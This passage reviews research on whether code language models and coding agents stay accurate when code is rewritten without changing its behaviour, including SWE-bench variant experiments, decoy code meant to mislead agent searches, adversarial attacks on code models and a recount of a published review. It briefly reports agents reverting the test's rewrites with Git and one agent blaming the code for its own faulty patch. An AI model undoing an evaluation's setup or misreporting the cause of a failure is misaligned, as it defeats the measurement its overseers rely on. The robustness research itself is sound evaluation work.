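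Some evidence suggests that models also rely on names when predicting a program's output, a task that requires no knowledge of the program's purpose. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) found that renaming variables cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 99.24% to about 76.4%, though the average fall across models was only 4.3 points. GPT-5.2 did equally badly after other rewrites that preserved behaviour, so it may have recognised the original programs rather than depended on their names. Le and colleagues found signs of such memorisation in GPT-4o. When they changed the inputs to LiveCodeBench programs, the model gave the answer for the old input 13 times with the original names and only twice with misleading ones.

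Misleading names avoid much of the problem of lost evidence. If a tester renames `count_long` to `delete_long`, the body still counts words and deletes nothing, so a model that writes "deletes long words" has followed the name rather than the code. The best comparison is with a hidden name, because both versions remove the original clue. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's results, a misleading function name lowered PaLM 2's BLEU score by three points more than a hidden one did, while for Llama 2 70B the difference was 0.02 points.

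This works only when the code contradicts the new name. Nothing in the body of `density` conflicts with its name, so a model that describes it as a density calculation is reading the program correctly. BLEU would still score that comment lower, because the old reference describes velocity.

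## Tests of coding agents on whole repositories

A coding agent can recover from mistakes that a model answering only once can't correct. Suppose a user reports a fault in `count_long`. The agent searches the project for the function, edits it, runs the tests and tries again if any fail. If a tester has renamed the variable `total` to `VAR_0` and the agent still writes `total`, the program crashes and the agent can correct the name. But the agent also has to find the right lines among thousands of files, and altered names or dead code can lead it to the wrong lines.

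SWE-bench, the family of repair benchmarks that includes SWE-bench Verified, is convenient for testing the robustness of coding agents. Each task has an issue description, a repository and two sets of tests. One set fails until the agent fixes the issue, and the other already passes and must keep passing. A tester can rewrite the repository, leave the tests unchanged and see whether the agent still succeeds.

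### Random variants of a repository

*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the most careful test of this kind so far, which uses 14 transformations of Python code.

| Group | Transformations |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Swap the `if` and `else` branches; split `if a and b` into two nested conditions; turn `a < b` into `b > a`; add a double negation |
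| Loops | Rewrite a `for` loop as a `while` loop; repeat the body of a `while` loop inside itself |
| Names and values | Rename a local variable; swap the operands of a sum or product; split a text string into two joined parts |
| Code with no effect | Add a condition that is always true; add an error handler that only passes the error on; add an `if False` block |
| Decoys | Store a phrase from the issue in a variable that nothing reads; add an empty-running method named after one in the issue |

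The decoys are meant to interfere with the agent's search. If an issue mentions `count_long`, the agent will probably search for that name and may find a useless decoy as well as the real method.

To choose among the many possible rewrites, the team wrote a small programming language, VDL (Variant Distribution Language). A VDL program makes random choices about what to change and where, so each run produces a different variant of the repository. The program in the experiment works as follows:

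1. Draw three of the 14 transformations at random.
2. For each one, draw a number p between 0 and 1. Select every file that the reference fix changes, and each other source file with probability p.
3. In each selected file, apply the transformation at a random 70% of the places where it fits.
4. For decoys, use up to five names or phrases from the issue, and limit each to ten files.

The last step includes limits because agents without them had often noticed the strange code and restored the original with the version-control tool Git.

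A rewrite that is safe in a single function can fail in a repository. The `for` loop rewrite calls Python's built-in function `next`, but a project may define its own function with that name. Changing `a + b` to `b + a` is safe for numbers but not for text. Adding a method that does nothing can change the behavior of a program that inspects its own list of methods. The software skips any place where it can't confirm that a change is safe.

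Mahmud and colleagues checked the transformations on three projects with about 43,000 tests in total. They applied each transformation separately, everywhere it could be used, and every test gave the same result as before. They also ran each variant's own tests before giving it to an agent, to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked. These checks are much stronger than ReCode's, though they can't detect a change in behaviour that no test covers.

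### Why each task needs many runs

The experiment covered 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set. Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks in two scaffolds: mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line, and OpenCode, which has separate tools for searching and editing and can hand work to sub-agents. Each of the eight model-scaffold combinations attempted each task 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 variants of it, for a total of 54 × 8 × 40 = 17,280 runs.

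The degradation for a task is

Δ = success rate on the original − success rate on the variants

If an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs on the original code and 15 of 20 on the variants, Δ, the drop in success rate, is 15 percentage points. The 20 new runs on the original code serve as a control, which the CodeNet experiment on unit tests lacked.

One run of each kind would reveal very little. Suppose one agent solves a task 70% of the time however the code is written, while a fragile agent's success rate falls from 70% to 50% on the variants. With one run on the original and one on a variant, the possible results are:

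| Result | Unaffected agent | Fragile agent |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on the original, fails on the variant | 21% | 35% |
| Fails on the original, succeeds on the variant | 21% | 15% |
| Same result on both | 58% | 50% |

A tester who sees the agent succeed and then fail can't tell which agent it is. With one run of each kind on 26 such tasks, the 95% margin of error on the fragile agent's average drop would be about 26 points, more than the true drop of 20. With 20 runs of each kind, the margin shrinks to about 6 points. For a single task, the margin would still be about 30 points even with 20 runs, too wide to show reliably that the task has become harder.

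Using a new variant for every run also makes the estimate more precise. Let σ² be the variance of the agent's true success rate from one variant to another, and ν the average variance of a single run on a given variant. With R runs in total and K runs per variant, the variance of the estimated success rate is

(Kσ² + ν) / R

For a fixed total number of runs, the standard error is smallest when K, the number of runs per variant, is 1. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of the variants and 50% on the rest, σ² is 0.04 and ν is 0.17. One run on each of 20 variants then gives a standard error of about 10 points, while five runs on each of four variants give about 14.

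Noise of this size is normal for agents. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their calculations imply that a tester needs about nine runs to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain.

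### Small losses, unevenly spread

The average success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In six of them, the 95% interval excluded zero. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus with mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. The table averages the results over the four models.

| Scaffold and benchmark | Success on the original | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, Verified | 89.05% | 1.25 points |
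| OpenCode, Verified | 81.20% | 1.65 points |
| mini-SWE-agent, Pro | 76.35% | 1.88 points |
| OpenCode, Pro | 79.33% | 3.65 points |

If the variants had no effect, about one of the 16 intervals would exclude zero by chance. Six did, which is good evidence that some agents were affected. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals may be slightly too narrow, because the method treats a task that succeeded in all 20 runs as having no uncertainty. A stricter calculation that holds for any number of runs gives a margin of error of 7 to 8 points, which is larger than every drop in the study.

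Three tasks account for about two-thirds of Opus's 6.7-point drop. On the other 23, it lost about 2.5 points on average. The four-model average drop of 1.88 points implies that the other three models lost about 0.3 points on average in the same setting. Some tasks became easier after the rewrites. On one task from the plotting library Seaborn, the success rate of MiniMax with OpenCode rose by 55 points.

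No ranking of the models by robustness held across scaffolds and benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE-agent, the smallest loss of the four models, and 5.2 points with OpenCode, the largest. Opus had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro with mini-SWE-agent and the smallest with OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the combination of model, scaffold and codebase rather than on the model alone. They may be right, but the differences are only a few points and the margins of error are nearly as large, so chance alone would reorder the four models. Their finding that the simpler scaffold is more robust is also uncertain, because it rests on a gap of 0.4 points on SWE-bench Verified.

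The choice of tasks may also have favoured the original code. The team picked tasks that Opus had already solved, so that its success rate had room to fall. If the way a program is written makes a task slightly easier or harder, tasks chosen this way will tend to have original code that suits Opus. Its success rate would then fall on any rewritten version, even if rewritten code is no harder in general.

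The effect on cost was more consistent. Among successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, cost rose in all eight combinations, by as much as 23%, mostly because agents read more text at each step. The number of steps never rose by more than 9.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, cost rose clearly only with OpenCode.

Because each variant mixes three transformations, the results don't show which ones caused the drops. In ReCode, nearly all of the apparent sensitivity to syntax came from dead code, and something similar could be true here. Mahmud and colleagues describe VDL programs that would apply one transformation at a time, use only ordinary refactorings or leave the files that need fixing untouched, but have not run them. They drew variants at random, so an attacker who searched for harmful ones could cause larger drops.

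### How the agents failed

Mahmud and colleagues read 20 logs closely and found four patterns.

- **Misled searches.** Opus searched a library-catalogue project for a keyword from the issue and found several decoy strings that contained it.
- **Restored code.** MiniMax saw in the project's history that the latest commit had added the odd code, and reverted it before making its fix.
- **Unnecessary repairs.** Opus simplified some of the rewritten code while fixing the bug, which made its patch larger and gave it more chances to break something.
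- **Wrong diagnoses.** A test failed after Kimi edited the testing tool pytest. The failing code contained a split text string, and Kimi blamed the string instead of its own edit and submitted the faulty patch.

In the last case, feedback failed because the agent wrongly attributed a correctly reported test error to the strange code. The second pattern affects the measurement, since an agent that restores the original repository is no longer working on the variant.

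These logs can't show how common each pattern is. The team picked 12 of them for features such as a large drop or an unusual cost, and a language model helped select the other eight from 115 failed runs by looking for signs that the rewrites had mattered. Some of the variation was unrelated to the rewrites. In one task, the instructions required a change that broke an existing test but told the agent not to alter any tests. Three models kept returning to this conflict without resolving it, while a successful run left the test failing.

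### Feedback without a search

The C-to-Rust study, *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, helps to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of searching. Its system translates one C file at a time, so the model doesn't have to search a repository. A compiler checks the Rust program, and another tool then runs the C and Rust programs on random inputs and compares the results. If either check fails, the system sends the errors back to the model, which gets up to five attempts in total.

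The evaluation used 50 files, 30 of them internal automotive code that the models should not have seen in training. With GPT-4o mini, pass@5 rose from 0.69 without feedback to 0.78 after one round of feedback, but only to 0.79 after four.

The team then applied 51 changes to the C code, from new indentation to restructured functions. With feedback, the average pass@5 was practically the same as for the original files, and without feedback it was only 0.01 lower. This is consistent with feedback protecting against harmless changes, but the support is weak because the score barely fell without it.

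One change, in which a language model moved blocks of code into new functions, did make translations fail noticeably more often. Programmers often make this kind of change, and it may be harder for models than the artificial edits in most robustness tests. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that rewrites modelled on real commits cut the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex from 63.3% to 36.8%, while synthetic rewrites, such as renaming and adding dead code, cut it to 45.0%.

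Variants can also improve results. In the C-to-Rust study, taking the best result from 20 variants of each file raised pass@5 by up to 9%. One success is enough because the system can check which translation is correct. But 20 variants also require many more attempts. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated 44 of the 50 files at least once in 20 ordinary runs, so repetition alone might have achieved much of the gain.

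### Two studies that disagree about names

*Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested Claude Code, running mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex, running on GPT-5.1-codex. The two commercial agents worked on 25 tasks from two Java projects, with ten runs per version of the code. The first rewritten version had new names for about 900 classes, methods and variables per task. The second added restructured conditions and loops, and the third added a different order of methods.

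| Agent | Renamed | Also restructured | Also reordered | Typical spread between identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | +2.6 | +1.6 | +2.1 | 3.6 |
| Codex | −0.3 | +1.3 | +0.1 | 10.6 |

The first three columns give the change in average score, in percentage points. None of the changes was significant, and all were smaller than the standard deviation between identical runs. Claude Code's apparent gain came largely from fewer runs failing to compile, about four after renaming compared with ten on the original.

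A non-significant result doesn't prove that nothing changed, so Drăgoi also tested whether the scores were equivalent, meaning within 2.5 points of the original. They were for 19 of 25 tasks with Claude Code and 13 of 24 with Codex. Results for the other tasks were inconclusive. Both agents appeared to search and read about 14% to 16% more in the fully rewritten version, but only one of these four increases was significant, and it came from just 13 tasks.

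The scoring may make the agents look more robust than they are. Drăgoi recorded the share of tests that passed, while SWE-bench counts a task as solved only if all the required tests pass. Most tasks had between 100 and 400 tests, many of which passed before the agent did anything. If only five of 200 tests depend on the fix, a rewrite that stops an agent from solving the task could lower its score from 100% to just 97.5%, if the agent breaks nothing.

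Drăgoi contrasts these results with earlier studies in which models without tools lost accuracy after similar rewrites, and suggests that feedback explains the difference. The comparison can't establish this, because the earlier studies used other models and tasks. Running the same model on the same tasks with and without the ability to run tests would test this directly. That would be expensive, since Drăgoi's runs cost about $1,200, and they also took over 570 hours of computing time. In one version of one task, ten runs with identical scores used anywhere from 1.7 million to 19.1 million tokens.

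In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects on SWE-bench Verified. They changed the tasks in four ways, separately and together, and ran the agents in mini-SWE-agent. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Issue reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
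| Names and file paths replaced | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Functions and classes reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Code near the fault rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

Replacing names did the most harm. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell further, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage into training data. With all four changes, over 80% of the extra actions that GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek took were for exploring the repository rather than editing or testing. In one task from the web framework Django, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

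Chen and colleagues' results may differ from Drăgoi's largely because they chose new names differently. Drăgoi asked a language model for names that meant nearly the same as the old ones, while Chen and colleagues replaced parts of names with other plausible words, so that Django's `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`. Both teams updated the issue text to match, so an agent could still search for the names it mentioned. But "ledger" doesn't suggest a database query, so a programmer new to the project would probably also take longer to find the right file. Mahmud and colleagues renamed only local variables, which agents seldom need to search for, and found smaller drops than Chen and colleagues did.

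Chen and colleagues instead argue that the losses occurred because the models had seen these public repositories in training and relied on the original names. To test this, they gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 17.27% of them both before and after all four changes, which suggests that the changes don't in themselves make tasks harder.

That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because 17.27% of 110 is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes. A similar loss on the new tasks would be four or five, which chance could easily hide. Better evidence that the models remembered the old tasks comes from a test in which people revealed each issue piece by piece without showing the code. Each model recalled details it had not been given in more than 65% of the tasks. Familiarity with the old tasks and the loss of meaningful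 names could both contribute to the drop. Replacing names with close synonyms in both old and new tasks would help separate the two effects.

### Rewriting the issue instead of the code

Rewording the issue made little difference in that experiment. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *RealSWE*, which separates the effect of wording from the effect of information. They compared SWE-bench issues with 718 real requests to coding agents and found that 88% of the real requests and 7% of the benchmark issues contained little beyond a statement of the problem. They then rewrote 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro to resemble the real requests, and seven models attempted each version three times.

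The rewritten requests lowered the success rate by 6.4 points on average, and every model did worse. The order of the models also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro moving from fourth place to second. But these requests differed from the originals in both style and content. For four of the models, the team changed one thing at a time:

| Change to a bug report | Average effect on success |
|---|---|
| Casual style, same information | 0.0 points |
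| Also without extra details, system information and steps to reproduce the bug | −1.8 points |
| Also without the desired behaviour | −8.0 points more |

Only the last step had a consistent effect, and it was significant for all four models. So most of the 6.4-point drop is not a failure of robustness. If a user writes only that `count_long` gives the wrong number for some list, an agent or a human programmer has to guess whether words of exactly n characters should count, and either could fail the hidden tests, which accept only one answer.

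Kim and colleagues also found no significant effect of style on requests for new features, though performance fell by an average of 1.8 points. In both studies, rewording affected agents less than it affected some older models in function-level tests, perhaps because the repository supplies context that a short prompt lacks. But newer models also handle superficial changes well without tools, so access to the repository may not be the reason.

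All of these experiments fix the repository and the request before the agent starts. *SWE-Shift* (2026) instead changes the workspace mid-task and reports that agents often fail tasks they solve when nothing changes. These experiments also rely on tests that can accept faulty patches. When *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, leading agents' scores fell by about 11 to 17 points.

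## How far the research covers generative models, and why it came late

The most detailed count of robustness studies comes from Asgari and colleagues, who reviewed 45 studies published between 2019 and 10 September 2024. Each study rewrote code without changing its behaviour and checked how a model responded. By their count, 62.2% of the studies tested encoder-only models, 42.2% tested encoder-decoder models and 26.7% tested decoder-only models. (The shares add up to more than 100% because many studies tested several kinds.)

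These figures support the claim that research on generative models lagged. However, the true share for decoder-only models within the 45 studies is about half the published figure, and the review missed relevant work, including ReCode.

### Recounting the models

Asgari and colleagues list the studies that tested each model, and the 26.7% corresponds to 12 of them. Five tested GPT-type models, and two of those also tested Code Llama. Another five tested ASTNN, and the last two tested SequenceR and Recoder, which repair faulty code.

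ASTNN splits a program's syntax tree into statements and combines them into a single representation, which a classifier turns into a label, so it isn't a decoder-only model. SequenceR and Recoder generate code, but both encode the faulty program first, so they belong with the encoder-decoder models.

That leaves five of the 45 studies, or 11%. Asgari and colleagues left the completion experiment by Hooda and colleagues out of their table of models, although it is one of the 45 and tested StarCoder and Code Llama. Including it brings the total to six, or 13%.

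| Architecture | Published count | Recount | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-only | 28 (62.2%) | 30 (66.7%) | ASTNN and GCN, a graph network, belong here |
| Encoder-decoder | 19 (42.2%) | 23 (51.1%) | The published total is too low for the models listed |
| Decoder-only | 12 (26.7%) | 6 (13.3%) | Only GPT-type models, Code Llama and StarCoder remain |

The encoder-only group is also broader than its name suggests, because it includes older networks such as the LSTM and code2vec. Of the group's 28 studies, 12 tested these older networks but neither CodeBERT nor GraphCodeBERT. The other 16, or 36% of all the studies reviewed, tested at least one of those two models. The comparison people usually have in mind, between CodeBERT and its relatives and GPT and its relatives, is therefore 16 studies to 6.

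### Recounting the tasks

| Task | Studies | Share of the 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 13 | 29% |
| Method name prediction | 13 | 29% |
| Code summarisation and comment generation | 9 | 20% |
| Identifying a program's author | 8 | 18% |
| Code completion | 4 | 9% |
| Translation between languages | 3 | 7% |
| Code repair | 2 | 4% |
| Code from a description | 0 | 0% |
| Unit-test generation | 0 | 0% |

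The review lists the ACCENT study under comment generation and eight others under code summarisation, so comment generation has a share of only 2%. Both names describe the same task, and the nine studies together make it the most studied writing task.

Of the 45 studies, 15 tested generation tasks (summarisation, completion, translation or repair). Most of these 15 used encoder-decoder models and only five included a decoder-only model, so generation tasks were less neglected than decoder-only models.

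Few of the studies ran the code the models wrote. The review lists one of them under pass@1 and gives its task as code generation, but that study is about translation. Hooda and colleagues also ran unit tests, though the review records their measure under another name.

The absence of unit-test generation is surprising because programmers often use models for it. Test code made up 11.1% of the functions in GitHub Copilot data that Asgari and colleagues cite.

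### What the search missed

Asgari and colleagues searched four publishers' databases for papers whose titles, keywords or abstracts contained a term from each of two lists. The first list had words such as "metamorphic" and stems such as "adversar" and "perturb". The second had terms such as "code models", "ML4SE" and "LLM4Code". Neither list included "robustness" or "code generation".

ReCode's abstract mentions perturbations, but it uses the phrase "code generation models", which does not contain the exact phrase "code models". ReCode also appeared at a computational linguistics conference rather than with one of the four publishers. The database search returned 455 records, of which 25 qualified. Asgari and colleagues chose the other 20 studies by hand from thousands of Google Scholar results. They presumably added DIP, a dead-code attack from the same conference volume as ReCode, at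 that stage. They could have added ReCode then too, but it isn't among the review's 151 references.

The omission led to some mistaken conclusions. Asgari and colleagues say that nobody had yet used HumanEval or MBPP for metamorphic testing, although ReCode had used both in 2022. They say the same of CodeContests, although Hooda and colleagues had used it in a study that the review includes.

Another reason no studies were counted for generating code from descriptions is that a study had to change code to qualify, so tests that only reworded the request were out of scope. That rule excludes the Copilot paraphrases of Mastropaolo and colleagues and the surveyed wording changes in NLPerturbator. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* mentions another such study, in which Improta and colleagues replaced or omitted words in requests for code used in penetration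 testing. Mastropaolo's team had already tested Copilot with changes to the plain-language part of a prompt when Asgari and colleagues called such changes a new dimension for testing commercial models.

The five-attack comparison by Du and colleagues, which did change code, is missing as well. Adding it and ReCode would raise the decoder-only total to 8 of 47 studies, or 17%. That figure is rough, because a search for missing studies of encoder-only models would probably find some too.

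### Whether the gap has closed

Research since the review has closed much of the gap for some tasks and little of it for others.

| Task | Studies in the review | Position in 2025 and 2026 | Examples of the newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code from a description | 0 | Many tests, mostly of short functions | Claude Opus 4, GLM-4.5 |
| Code completion | 4 | Few controlled tests, mostly on half-written functions | Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1 mini |
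| Unit-test generation | 0 | Two tests with harmless rewrites | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Comment generation | 9 | Several tests, mostly of renaming | Qwen3-Coder 480B, Llama 4 Maverick |
| Repository repair | 0 with agents | Several tests, all from 2026 | GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |

Generating code from descriptions is now the most studied task. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025) combines ReCode's changes with six from OpenAttack, a toolkit for attacking language models, and sorts them by size (character, word or sentence) and by target (code, description or comment). Changes to words did the most harm, and changes to whole sentences did the least. Llama 3, a general model, was more robust than the specialised Code Llama in some tests.

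Testing of code completion has advanced less. In Liu's study, 38% of the prompts included part of the solution, and Rabbi and colleagues also tested half-written functions. Both studies are closer to ReCode's test than to work in an editor. The two completion tests that used the newest models covered only outdated function definitions and prompts cut off in the middle of a token.

Haroon and colleagues wrote in 2026 that earlier studies of unit-test generation had largely overlooked what happens when the code changes. Their experiment and the study of hardware assertions still provide very little evidence about such a common use of code models.

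Research on repository-level tasks has grown fastest. It has started to cover more than bug repair, though the benchmarks are still few and closely related. Chen and colleagues, for example, applied the rewrites from *Schrödinger's Code Repository* to SWE-QA, where an agent answers questions about a project. Scores fell by 0.75 to 4.64 points, and agents took 18% to 43% more actions.

### Why the work came late

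Nobody seems to have asked researchers why they chose their tasks and models, so any explanation for the delay rests on circumstantial evidence. The explanation that best fits this evidence is the convenience of existing datasets and methods, together with the age of the models. Other explanations account for why certain kinds of test are missing, but not for the overall delay.

| Explanation | Where it comes from | What it predicts |
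|---|---|---|
| Output is hard to judge | Stated by Wang and colleagues for text generation | Few tests of comments, more of code that can run |
| Labelled datasets already existed | Stated by Asgari and colleagues as a likely reason | Tests follow the release of good benchmarks |
| Queries cost too much | Stated by the ReCode and CodeFort teams for their own choices; inferred for the field | Few searches, but plenty of simple tests |
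| Weights are closed | Stated by Asgari and colleagues as an obstacle; inferred as a cause | Plenty of tests on open models |
| Outputs are random | Stated by Mahmud and colleagues as a difficulty with agents; inferred as a cause | Late tests of agents, early tests with greedy decoding |
| Generative models are newer | Inferred | A similar delay after each kind of model appears |
| Research communities are separate | Fragmentation stated by Asgari and colleagues; its effect inferred | Missed work and rival claims to be first |

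Generated comments are hard to judge. Chen and colleagues, who developed CGBridge, used a judge model because renaming invalidates word-overlap scores such as ROUGE. Yet comments were the most studied writing task in the review. Researchers could still report scores from BLEU and similar metrics, even if these measured correctness poorly.

ReCode pointed out that code should have been easier to test because it can run, but it received less attention. Generated unit tests can also run, and none of the 45 studies examined them. The lack of a good oracle, meaning a reliable way to judge whether an output is correct, therefore better explains the weakness of robustness tests for comments than the small number of robustness tests for generative models.

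Researchers still test new generative models on tasks with a fixed answer. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 by asking them to predict what a program outputs. Converting loops and swapping `if` and `else` branches lowered their accuracy sharply. This task is close to labelling, because the correct output stays the same after every rewrite. The results don't show whether the models would write worse code after the same changes.

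The availability of ready-made datasets fits the timing of the research better. Eight of the 13 clone-detection studies in the review used either BigCloneBench or a similar set of competition programs. HumanEval and MBPP appeared in 2021, ReCode adapted both the next year, and many later tests reused them. Most tests of coding agents use SWE-bench tasks. But a dataset is not enough by itself. CodeXGLUE offered data for completion, translation and repair in 2021, and those tasks remained rare in the review.

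The argument that search-based attacks take too much computation needs more care, because its best-known figure concerns training. In *CodeFort*, Zhang and colleagues explain why they didn't train their models on such attacks. CodeAttack hides each input token in turn, so an input of n tokens needs at least n runs of the model. Trying l replacements for every token raises the number to about n × l. For an input of 4,096 tokens, a typical limit for the models they considered, that means at least 4,096 runs, and about 205,000 in the worst case with 50 replacements per token.

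In training, the search has to be repeated for every attacked example. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their 6-billion-parameter model for 5,000 steps with 256 examples each, and perturbed a quarter of them. Searching for an attack on each of those 320,000 examples would take at least 1.3 billion runs if every example filled the window. A test on HumanEval has only 164 prompts, so it would take about 672,000 runs at the same rate, and fewer in practice because the prompts are short.

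For comparison, Du and colleagues made over 100 million queries, but to models about a fiftieth the size of the smallest Code Llama. A generator also has to produce a whole program for each query, not just a label. The compute required therefore makes searches on large generators unattractive, but it doesn't rule them out on smaller ones.

The computation required can't explain a shortage of simple tests either. Each altered prompt requires only one more answer from the model, and ReCode uses at most about 100 altered versions per problem. Asgari and colleagues found that simple methods without search were the most common kind even for the small models in their review.

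Closed weights also have a limited effect on robustness testing. A tester without access to the weights can still change a prompt and check the output, as the CCTEST team and Mastropaolo's team did with Copilot. GPT-J, CodeGen and StarCoder all had public weights, yet each appears in only one of the 45 studies. If access had been the main obstacle, researchers would probably have tested these models much more.

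Randomness in model output was manageable in tests of single functions, because greedy decoding removes most of it. It is a bigger problem for agents, because each task needs many runs, and Mahmud and colleagues had to limit the number of tasks to fit their computing budget. Capable agents are also recent, so we can't tell whether randomness or recency did more to delay their testing.

The work on generators wasn't especially late relative to when the models were released. CodeBERT came out in February 2020, and the ALERT attack on it followed in 2022. OpenAI described Codex in July 2021, CCTEST tested Copilot by August 2022, and ReCode appeared that December, 17 months after the Codex paper. Earlier attempts include a 2021 paper by Anand, Kayal and Singh on the adversarial robustness of code generation, and a brief 2022 robustness study, mentioned by Wang and colleagues, that drew very large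 numbers of samples per problem. The review's window opened in 2019, and neither Codex nor HumanEval had been released in its first two years.

Researchers who attacked CodeBERT could reuse methods such as MHM, which other teams had built for older labelling models. Those methods assume that the right answer stays the same when the code is changed, which isn't always true when a generative model has to continue the code.

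CodeFort provides some evidence that methods for encoders don't transfer easily to generative models. Training a model to give similar representations to the original and rewritten versions of a program had made encoders more robust, but it raised the average robust pass rate of a 350-million-parameter CodeGen model only from 7.5% to 7.8%. Ordinary training on rewritten code raised it to 10.6%. These results concern training rather than testing, but they suggest why mature tools for CodeBERT did not quickly lead to equally mature tools for GPT models.

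The gap looks larger than it is because the research is split among separate communities. Asgari and colleagues note that authors describe similar tests as metamorphic testing, counterfactual examples, adversarial attacks or obfuscation. Task names also vary. Liu and colleagues call all their tasks code completion, although 62% of their prompts contain only imports, a function's first line and a description, which most researchers would call code generation. They also write that existing work has neglected plain-language inputs, even though ReCode, which they build on, changes them too.

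Claims to be first are another sign of this. Mahmud and colleagues described their August 2026 experiment as, to their knowledge, the first systematic robustness test of repository-level agents. *RepoMirage*, which also uses perturbations to test code agents, had appeared in May 2026. Teams can easily miss each other's work when research moves this fast, so such claims are weak evidence that a topic is unexplored.

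### What is still thinly covered

The studies cover a narrow range of programming languages, though not in the same way for every kind of model. In the review, 33 studies used Java, 19 used Python and 15 used C or C++. Asgari and colleagues report 24 for C and C++ together because they count nine studies twice. JavaScript appears in five studies, C#, Go and Ruby in four each, PHP in three and TypeScript in one.

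Tests of code writing mostly use Python, because HumanEval and MBPP are Python benchmarks. Rabbi and colleagues extended them to Java, C++ and JavaScript, and other teams have tested translation from C to Rust and assertions for circuits. *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs* (2025) covers a much older language that many businesses still use. Controlled tests of code writing in C#, Go or PHP are hard to find. One study of small open models is too little coverage for JavaScript, which is among the languages that programmers use most with Copilot, according to the data Asgari and colleagues cite.

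Only three studies in the review rewrote library calls, because it is difficult to check that such a rewrite doesn't change what the program does. In Python, `os.path.join(a, b)` and `Path(a) / b` both combine two parts of a file path, but the first returns a string and the second returns a `Path` object. If the first were replaced with the second, a program that later adds text to the result would crash.

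The most common changes may not be the most revealing for generators. The most harmful changes were misleading comments in TREAT and moving code into new functions in the C-to-Rust study, but both are uncommon in the review.

Realistic edits are also scarce. Haroon and colleagues considered using real code changes but feared that the changes and their tests were already in the models' training data. They judged it infeasible to write many new realistic changes by hand, so they used automatic edits.

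Researchers know little about how changes interact. The 121 transformations in the review form 7,260 pairs, ignoring order. Mahmud and colleagues combined three transformations in each variant but did not test them separately. Chen and colleagues tested four changes to SWE-bench tasks both separately and together, which allows a rough comparison.

| Model | Sum of the four separate losses | Loss with all four together |
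|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10.2 points | 8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.0 points | 11.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.6 points | 6.0 points |

For all three models, the combined loss was smaller than the sum of the separate losses, perhaps because several changes broke the same tasks. If the changes had made one another worse, the combined loss should have been larger than the sum. Agents' scores vary by a few points between runs, so only the difference for DeepSeek is large enough to suggest a real overlap.

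There is also no common measure of robustness. Asgari and colleagues found over 60 labels for metrics in the 45 studies, some of which were different names for the same metric. Few of the studies gave confidence intervals. Work outside the review has added more metrics, such as ReCode's Robust Pass, the relative degradation in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* and EvaLooop's Average Sustainable Loops. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) instead estimates the smallest change to a description that would make a model's program wrong.

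Publishing the results for every prompt and run would help even more than a shared formula. Readers could then calculate the average loss, the worst case and the number of answers that changed in each direction. They can't convert one measure into another from the published averages alone. Asgari and colleagues recommend releasing the results for each prompt and run.

Some new papers test older models. Paul and colleagues, writing in November 2026, tested Gemini Pro, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon 7B, all from 2023 or earlier. They could rank the four with confidence and found that the models were less robust on complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multi-threading. The method may be useful for current models, but the ranking is little evidence of how robust they are. The newest of the six models that Rabbi and colleagues tested dates from 2024, and Liu and colleagues still included GPT-J,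 from 2021.

Robustness tests of agents and of unit-test generation tend to use more recent models. For agents, this is partly because older models solve so few repository tasks that their scores cannot drop much. On function-level benchmarks, the strongest models already solve most of the original problems and may have memorized some of them, so testing current models also requires harder and newer tasks.
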